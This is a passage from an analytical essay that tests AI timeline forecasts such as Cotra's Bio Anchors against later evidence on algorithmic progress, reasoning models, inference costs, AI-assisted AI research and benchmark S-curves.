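David Schneider-Joseph raised a narrower problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how much less efficient an AI would be than a brain by comparing human designs with natural ones, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had nothing to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But Cotra's model uses the result as the state of algorithms in 2020 and applies the yearly discount from then on.

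Moving the base year by ten years changes the requirement by 1.2 orders of magnitude with Cotra's usual discount, and by 4.8 with the measured threefold yearly gain, which is more than Crox's entire reduction. The problem doesn't affect the whole requirement, because Cotra took the amount of training data from experiments with networks of the time. She also compared existing AI systems with animals of similar computing power, for example a StarCraft program with a honeybee, and that comparison depends on the date. But it is hard to say how much of her estimate is tied to 2020.

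### Nostalgebraist and Barnett

Nostalgebraist's objection about Moore's law was part of a wider complaint that such an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers, and that Cotra had spent her time on the other numbers. Algorithmic progress came up almost as an aside. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that Moore's law is only one of many background assumptions and hasn't failed, but that algorithmic progress turned out to be "where all the action was".

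The calculations support nostalgebraist on the central date, since correcting the growth rate moves the simple formula's date much further than even a thousandfold change in the compute requirement does. The requirement matters more for the spread of possible dates, because the anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude.

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett praised the report but objected, like Hobbhahn, that its fixed values for inputs such as hardware prices and algorithms hide uncertainty. He drew the opposite conclusion from Hobbhahn, however, because he thought the hardware forecast was too optimistic. The price of computation had recently halved about every 3.5 years, not every 2.5 as forecast, and he saw an 80% chance that the report's hardware milestones would come later than forecast. With his slower rate, the year-by-year calculation reaches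 10^35 FLOP in about 2050 instead of 2046. He suggested similar caution about other inputs that depend on hardware, possibly including algorithms.

Barnett also disputed Karnofsky's public statement that every way of running the analysis pointed to transformative AI this century, because Cotra's conservative settings put the median at 2100. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky conceded that his wording had been unclear. He had meant that the report tried many approaches, not that no plausible version could give a late date.

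Other readers questioned the hardware argument because it relied on the general price of computation rather than the price for large AI training runs, which could fall faster thanks to specialised chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic. The later measurements support this objection because they show FLOP per dollar rising by 35% to 60% a year, whereas Barnett's 3.5-year halving time corresponds to only 22%.

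Barnett's point about uncertainty has held up better, but one commenter replied that adding uncertainty to the model should also raise the probability of AI by 2030. At a growth rate of exactly 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow by 12 orders of magnitude by 2042. If the rate could instead be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.7-fold, the date could be as late as 2053 or as early as 2036. The late date moves further than the early one, but early dates still become more likely. Measured growth was 10.7-fold a year, far above this range and in the direction Barnett had thought less likely.

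## Looking for gains the model does not count

Compute-based timeline models assume that AI improves when developers train it with more compute or better algorithms. Since 2024, much of the improvement has come from changes that barely affect the size of a training run: more reinforcement learning after the main training, longer reasoning before each answer, and software that lets an AI use tools. A timeline model that leaves these out could give too late a date even if its growth rates and compute requirement were right.

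### How AI improves without a larger training run

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then refine it in post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training.

Around September 2024, developers learned to use much more post-training effectively. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding exercises, and becomes more likely to use the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers. If post-training takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only about 9%. A forecaster who counts FLOP would see almost no change, even though the new model may be far better.

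This training also teaches the model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) examines a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. O1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much inference-time compute, with no additional training.

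The returns are roughly logarithmic, so each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Brute force, which means attempting a problem many times, can produce a similar curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* therefore concludes that OpenAI's data can't show how much better o1 is than brute force.

Agent software runs a model repeatedly, carries out its commands and returns the results to it. This lets the model run its code, read the error message and fix the mistake, rather than having to write correct code at the first attempt. On a test covering about 100 academic fields, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% with tools such as a search engine and a calculator, more than three percentage points higher than without them. The software's own contribution is hard to measure because every extra step also uses inference-time compute.

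METR's tests show the combined effect. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord explains that METR runs each model inside agent software until its performance levels off. From METR's chart for GPT-5, he estimated a cost of about $10 for a 45-minute task ($13 per hour of human work) and $240 for a two-hour task ($120 per hour). Spending about 25 times as much raised the time horizon 2.7-fold with no further training, which equals nearly six months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

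### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 just over five months later, in August. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. On the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 and GPT-5 scored 150.0. According to Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models had been improving by about six points a year, so a gain of that size would have taken them about two years.

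Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern.

Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training can get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training data and time, and Anthropic's models were already ahead in coding.

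Larger pretraining runs still improved models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate how much pretraining normally helps. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored about as well as that estimate implied, or better. Bio Anchors depends on the link between compute and performance, which still held, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

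The comparison also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. A forecaster who tracked only single training runs would have seen a decline even though the company's total spending on research compute grew.

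### Reasoning models and the 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

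A later analysis by Epoch AI estimates that ECI scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line was already almost five points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a closer comparison. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model built from V3, scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. The gain of 6.6 points equals more than a year of progress at the old rate. It may understate the effect, because V3 had already learned partly from the output of an earlier version of R1.

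If the trend for non-reasoning models had continued, the best score in August 2025 would have been about 138 instead of 150. By that estimate, reasoning models account for about half of the gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But developers moved their effort to reasoning models, and non-reasoning models might have improved faster if they hadn't. Epoch AI also counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there are no later non-reasoning models for comparison.

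The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on working under such limits. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. Reasoning models may have sped up progress less in other kinds of work.

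### Better training or longer reasoning

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calculates a compute-equivalent gain, which expresses the improvement in units a compute-based model can use. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within one family of models, then uses it to estimate how much pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model's score. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about nine times the pretraining compute of its likely predecessor. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, the gain ranged from 1 to 100 across tests and settings, with a central estimate of about 10.

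The gain varied between tasks. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement, but scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models did much better at mathematics, but barely better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken.

Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with extended thinking on and off, and attributed about half of the model's gain to better training and half to longer reasoning. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, objected that even with extended thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor. He estimated how the model's score rose with output length and compared the two models at the same length.

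| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Both analyses assume that Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet by adding reasoning training to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord's split is more careful because it compares outputs of equal length, but it doesn't mean that longer reasoning would have worked without the training, which taught the model to use chains up to 30 times as long productively.

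The two kinds of gain have different limits. Ord read from OpenAI's chart that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, while the same gain would take 100 times as much inference-time compute. Developers could make such large increases in reinforcement learning only because it started as a tiny share of training. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, in July 2025, had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

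Ord concluded that AI would progress more slowly and that timelines should lengthen. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) disputed the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis and better training methods can improve the returns. In one study, a newer method more than doubled the slope, although at much smaller scale. But Epoch AI had also thought post-training could not keep growing at its 2025 pace for much more than a year. After that, more reinforcement learning means visibly larger training runs, and a compute-based model once again counts the growth.

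By 2026, Ord expected only a modest slowdown that year. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he allowed for perhaps two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. The ECI showed no slowdown up to September 2026. But Ord had also pointed out that a benchmark that doesn't account for cost might not show a slowdown, since developers can keep raising scores by spending more on each answer.

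### The cost of inference

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured that spending from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (words or parts of words) each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token price available at the time. The cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Over the same period, the cost of reaching any fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

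The price of inference can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises. If each unit of inference becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as many units, the record costs ten times as much as the last one.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen at constant cost. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast after controlling for cost. On AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, it was 15% to 20% slower. For the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, controlling for cost did not change the trend, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of spending from the effect of time, because spending rose over time.

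Ord found a similar pattern in METR's results. The agents he examined cost between 40 cents and $40 per hour of human work at their most economical task length, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. But o3 cost about $350 per hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the limit of its ability, and failed half the time. Ord warned that METR had only estimated OpenAI's prices, so the true costs for its models could be several times lower. Even so, he saw moderate evidence that higher spending had driven part of the growth in time horizons, and he expected practical use to fall further behind METR's trend over time.

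Epoch AI replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release, and so missed how quickly older abilities become cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI acknowledged that such figures may overstate the abilities of small models trained on the output of larger ones, because these models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

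The two positions are compatible. Ord describes the price of a new ability when it first appears, and Epoch AI describes how that price changes afterwards. Suppose the first AI able to do a job costs ten times as much as a person. If its price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it becomes competitive within a year and a half. Starting at 100 times the human price, it would become competitive within three years. This delay could matter for transformative AI, which must run in many copies to change the economy, but it is too short to return the forecast to 2050.

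### Counting the same gain twice

Multiplying Bio Anchors' effective compute by another factor of ten to include these gains could count them twice, depending on how the algorithmic estimate already in the calculation was made. Epoch AI's definition of software progress includes reasoning, because reasoning lets a smaller training run reach the same score.

The usual estimate of threefold progress a year covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reasoning training, which MIRI's much higher estimate includes. When discussing the MIRI estimate, its author compared reasoning training to the transformer, an earlier design that everyone counts as algorithmic progress. He conceded that the comparison may be improper if the newer models need less training only because they use more compute for each answer.

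Consider a two-year period in which physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, pretraining algorithms improve threefold a year, and reasoning arrives once with a gain worth ten times the compute. One way of accounting lists each gain separately:

**13 (physical compute) × 9 (pretraining algorithms) × 10 (reasoning) ≈ 1,200**

The other way compares the new model with an old one of equal performance. The new model needs 90 times less training compute, so its algorithmic factor is 90:

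**13 (physical compute) × 90 (all algorithmic gains) ≈ 1,200**

Either is correct. Multiplying the second total by ten for reasoning gives about 12,000. This overstates effective compute tenfold and, at the measured growth rate, makes the forecast about a year too early.

Projecting the combined figure forward can cause a larger error. A 90-fold improvement over two years averages about 9.5-fold a year. If reasoning was a one-time gain, algorithms would improve by a factor of about 60,000 over the next ten years at the underlying rate of threefold a year. Projecting 9.5-fold a year instead would give a factor of about 6 billion, which is about 100,000 times too high.

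A hindcast can also double-count gains if it assumes that the training compute of the best models grew as fast as that of the largest training runs. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 3.6-fold a year would have given them about 25 times as much. The hindcast therefore overstates their compute by at least a factor of eight, which is close to the tenfold gain from reasoning. For this period, much of that gain replaced pretraining growth that the hindcast already counts, so adding all of it would again overstate the total.

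### Whether the missing gains change the date

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considers the 2024 change interesting but probably too small to matter over the many orders of magnitude in the forecast. A single tenfold gain does move the date by only one or two years, because it covers just one of the 12 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the Bio Anchors median.

His argument is weaker if 2024 also brought a lasting change in the rate of progress. Testing this requires a rough conversion from ECI points to effective compute. GPT-4.5 scored about 11 points more than GPT-4. It used ten times the pretraining compute and had two more years of better algorithms, which at the usual rate multiply effective compute by another nine. Together that is about two orders of magnitude, or roughly six points per order of magnitude. The old rate of 6 points a year then equals about one order of magnitude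 a year, in line with the measured growth of effective compute, and the new rate of 14 points a year equals about 2.3.

In late 2024, about seven of the 12 orders of magnitude remained. Covering them would take until about 2032 at the old rate and until late 2027 at the new rate. A lasting change of this kind could therefore account for the rest of the gap by itself.

There are good reasons to doubt the earlier date. Part of the faster progress came from expanding reinforcement learning from a very small base, which developers cannot repeat. The ECI is also skewed towards tasks that a program can check. By the same conversion, the best models of September 2026 would already have more than 10^32 FLOP of effective compute, the median requirement of the short-horizon anchor. Either that anchor is too low or the index overstates AI's progress towards transforming the economy.

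The 2024 change had a large effect on the pace people noticed, however it is interpreted. Observers compare this year's systems with last year's, and effective compute had normally grown by about an order of magnitude a year. The first reasoning models added most of a year's progress at once, and the best score then rose more than twice as fast as before. Someone who used GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August saw, in less than six months, as much improvement as the old rate would have produced in two years. Even if the final date moved by only a year, that person had good reason to think AI progress had sped up.

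## Testing whether AI is already speeding up AI research

An AI that helps researchers build a better AI may also speed up later research, because the better AI is a more useful assistant. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version of this loop, arguing that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion". A much weaker version might explain why AI has improved faster than the models predicted.

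Bio Anchors leaves out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model includes it, along with a similar loop through investment, and its median date is 2043, compared with 2052 for Bio Anchors, according to a comparison on Astral Codex Ten. But in the model's median scenario, AI takes over much of the research only around 2040. Feedback could explain the pace observed up to 2025 only if it became strong about fifteen years earlier than in that scenario.

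### From a share of the work to a faster pace

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* If AI did 26% of the labour without taking up any time, and people did the rest at their usual speed, work that used to take people 100 hours would take them 74. Research would then go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

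If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, progress 1.35 times as fast would now make them 3^1.35, or about 4.4, times as efficient each year. That would add 0.17 orders of magnitude a year to the growth of effective compute, which is already about one order of magnitude a year. In 2026, effective compute was about six orders of magnitude below the Bio Anchors median of 10^35 FLOP, so the faster growth would make it reach the median about ten months sooner.

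This is an upper-end illustration, because people still do some of the labour in the 26% of the work that AI leads. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Someone still has to choose the task, write the instruction and check the result.

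The 26% covers only the work Claude led. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and collaboration saves time too. For research to go twice as fast, people would have to spend half as many hours on the same amount of work. Even if the work Claude led took no human time, Claude would still have to save about three-eighths of the time on the roughly 64% it collaborated on.

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the other parts limit how much faster the whole job gets. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic when Claude began to write most of the company's code. In the example above, an AI that did its 26% a thousand times faster still couldn't raise the overall speed beyond 1.35 times the original.

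Research also depends on computing power for experiments, which more labour doesn't supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. The paper also says that if a company divides its budget sensibly, a 1% increase in one input raises research output by 1% times that input's share of spending. It cites another estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Raising labour 1.35-fold would then raise research output by a factor of only 1.35^(1/3), or about 11%, and effective compute would gain an extra 0.05 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.17.

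### Why the AI Futures Project moved its dates later

The model behind AI 2027 overestimated how much partly automated research would speed up progress. With median settings, it gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder if time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The group's new model of December 2025 gave December 2031, about five years later than the first date and three years later than the second. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year delay roughly as follows.

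| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments require computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI made researchers twice as productive and then stopped improving, algorithms would improve twice as fast forever. In practice, research effort has to keep growing to maintain the same pace, because the easiest improvements come first.

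Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. On that assumption, a single 1.35-fold boost to research effort leaves algorithms, in the long run, 1.35 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. In the earlier example, this would make the crossing about a month and a half earlier, not ten months. AI's contribution would have to keep growing every year to gain the full ten months.

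The old model also overestimated the speed-up from AI systems partway to the milestone. It assumed that a system halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide the square root of the final speed-up. If the superhuman coder made research five times as fast, the halfway system would make it 2.2 times as fast. The new model assigns these systems a much smaller speed-up. About half of the difference came from a bug in the old code, and the rest from a more optimistic curve.

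The revision also weakened the feedback loop after full automation. The AI Futures Project tests this loop by supposing that AI improves only in research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them), with no extra compute or better coding. In the 2025 model behind AI 2027, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so progress slows unless compute keeps growing. Doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations.

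### What AI companies have measured

At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. In a July note, METR (2026) converted one into the other with a formula derived from the same substitution function that Davidson used:

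**U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))**

Here U is the researcher's overall uplift, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, g is the speed-up on an hour of coding, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. As σ approaches 1, researchers keep dividing their time as before, and the uplift is 8^β. Someone who spent half the day coding before AI gets about 2.8 times as much done, and someone who spent a quarter of the day coding gets 1.7 times as much done. Varying σ between 0.5 and 2 hardly changes these results, provided g is adjusted so that code output still rises eightfold. The calculation treats every extra line of code as equally useful, so it probably overstates the uplift.

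Staff surveys give higher figures. Anthropic's researchers reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, similarly questioned how well people can judge their own productivity gains from AI. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

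Anthropic's own judgement in August was more cautious than its staff's. Its Risk Report described internal research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That fits the calculation from lines of code for someone who spent a quarter or a third of their time coding. It also fits the automation index, which rose steeply but from almost nothing. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions two weaknesses of the index, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI has done.

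OpenAI claimed in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. The research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human labour.

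But the same data show that people still had to do a lot. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so AI assistance may not have been the main reason. OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

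Ramez Naam, a futurist and author, concluded from OpenAI's data that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* He also saw no sign in September that progress had accelerated. In his essay that month calling for a slowdown, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

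Part of this disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Two METR researchers surveyed the definitions and found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous research or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential (METR, 2026). Amodei is clearly right under the weakest definition, and Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve itself. They disagree about how strong the feedback is.

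### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. They multiply three quantities to find out whether this is happening:

**return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms**

If the product is greater than 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms and research effort have grown at about the same rate. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that the ECI rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The remaining quantity, the gain in research productivity from each additional ECI point, must therefore be at least 1/6.5,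 or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when no study had established that AI sped up engineering at all. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the actual productivity gain was about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the 9% figure probably is too.

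To see why 9% is not enough, suppose that staff and compute stop growing after a year in which algorithms became three times as efficient. That year added about 7 ECI points, which make research 1.9 times as productive. The higher productivity leads to a further 1.9-fold improvement in algorithms, which adds 4 points and leads to only a 1.4-fold improvement after that. Progress fades because each round of improvement is 56% as large as the last, measured in orders of magnitude.

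A loop that fades can still speed up progress a great deal while outside inputs keep growing. Adding up the rounds (1 + 0.56 + 0.32 and so on) gives about 2.3, so any growth in staff or experiments would eventually produce more than twice as many orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress as it would without AI's help. If the true productivity gain since early 2025 was twofold instead of fourfold, the total is only about 1.4. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a different model, in which progress can be rapid without amplifying itself. A self-amplifying loop can also begin before any acceleration is visible.

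The 15% threshold depends heavily on how ECI points translate into compute. It uses an estimate of 6.5 points per factor of e. The rough conversion used earlier, six points per order of magnitude of effective compute, is only 2.6 points per factor of e, which raises the threshold to 38%. The 6.5 estimate may be too high because larger models also tend to be newer, so comparing models by training compute alone can mistake gains from better algorithms for gains from compute.

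This may help explain why others find the loop much weaker. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas a rise from 9% to 15% is less than a doubling. With the higher threshold and a twofold gain in productivity, the loop would have to be almost nine times as strong, which is within Naam's range.

Both estimates rely on past data, and Cunningham and colleagues think that each point is now worth more than it used to be. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. They also cite a test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview outperformed human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for 2025 Claude models. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, expects a sudden change like the one in mathematics, where AI went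 from unreliable addition to solving famous problems in about three years. According to Noahpinion, he argues that AI research similarly rewards persistence in working through many easy improvements.

However, mathematicians can check a proof without a large cluster of chips, whereas many ideas in AI research have to be tested in expensive training runs. AI may also help with only some parts of AI research. If two processes each use half of the compute in a training run and AI can improve only one of them, total compute can fall by at most half before the burst of progress ends. In the paper, METR researchers didn't find the evidence for any such bottleneck overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

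In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. METR asked them how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be triple the pace. The specialists' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI would come to outperform people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, they gave medians of 20.5% and 18%. The numbers are unreliable with so few participants, but most of them evidently did not think that strong research skills alone would triple the pace.

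### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest evidence that feedback has begun to matter is METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but AI's contribution is much harder to measure. METR guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration, in the passage that Noahpinion quotes.

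The guess implies a large speedup from AI. At the measured rates, effective compute grows by about 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, with 0.56 from physical compute and 0.48 from algorithms. If the total rate doubles while physical compute grows as before, algorithms have to contribute 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, over three times their usual amount. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes algorithmic progress 2.7 times as fast. Counting the reasoning gains of 2024 and 2025 as part of the earlier rate lowers this multiple to about two.

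Anthropic's statement in August that research was not yet twice as fast is hard to reconcile with the higher figure. It is consistent with values near the lower end of METR's range, where progress was 1.3 times as fast as before and accounting for AI's share of the increase would require algorithms to improve about 1.5 times as fast. AI's effect on research speed may also have grown between August and November. Around the release of Mythos Preview, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

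### The test of timing

AI can have caused faster progress only if it was contributing to research before progress sped up. The table lists the main signs of faster progress alongside what AI was contributing to research at the time.

| Period | Sign of faster progress | AI's part in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed; she moves her median to 2040 | Code per engineer at Anthropic flat |
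| 2024 | Best ECI score starts rising about 90% faster | Code per engineer still flat |
| 2025 | Time horizons keep doubling every few months | Code per engineer begins to climb |
| October 2025 onwards | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast | Claude leads under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August |

Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. At OpenAI, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and total agent working time did not overtake human working time until June. A large AI-driven speedup in research that began in 2026 cannot explain a gap that people noticed between 2022 and 2025. AI assistance may have contributed a little in 2025, but new models take months to develop, so a speedup that began that year would have had little time to affect the systems released before it ended.

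AI did contribute to its own progress earlier, when developers trained new models partly on text that older models had written, as DeepSeek did with V3. These figures don't include that benefit, but measured algorithmic progress already includes much of it, so adding it again as feedback would count much of it twice.

Whether AI has already sped up research matters less for forecasts of future progress. Someone in 2022 could reasonably have expected AI to speed up research by 2030 without believing that it already had, and Cotra moved her date earlier partly because she expected such a speedup. Adding this feedback to a model that lacks it can therefore make its date years earlier, even though feedback contributed almost nothing to the progress that first made the date look late.

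## Testing the impression of speed

The explanations so far assume that AI is approaching the milestone faster than the models predicted, but that impression could be wrong and the models' dates roughly right. Most people judge the pace of AI from benchmark scores, demonstrations and their own use of the tools. All of these can make progress look faster than it is, or AI look more useful than it is.

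### Why steady progress can look sudden

Scores on a benchmark usually follow an S-curve. They stay near zero while the questions are far too hard, then climb steeply and level off near 100%. A simple formula for this is

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))**

where a is the AI's ability and d is the difficulty of the test, measured on the same scale. Suppose ability starts at 0 and rises by exactly 1.5 units every year. The table shows the scores on a test of difficulty 4.5 and on a harder one of difficulty 7.5.

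| Year | Ability | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | Under 1% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 5% | Under 1% |
| 2 | 3 | 18% | 1% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 6 | 82% | 18% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 6 | 9 | 99% | 82% |

Ability grew at the same rate throughout, but someone who follows only the easier test sees scores barely change in the first year, rise 64 points between years 2 and 4, and then stop rising.

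The choice of tests makes this worse. A test can't be used to compare systems if they all score 0% or all score 100%, so researchers write tests that the best systems can partly do. In the example, people lose interest in the easier test around year 4 and switch to the harder one, where scores are about to rise 64 points in two years, so they are always watching a test whose scores are rising steeply. OpenAI's GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 professions, came out in September 2025, when the best models already beat human professionals on about 40% of the tasks, close to the steepest part of the curve. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, although by then the graders were AIs instead of humans.

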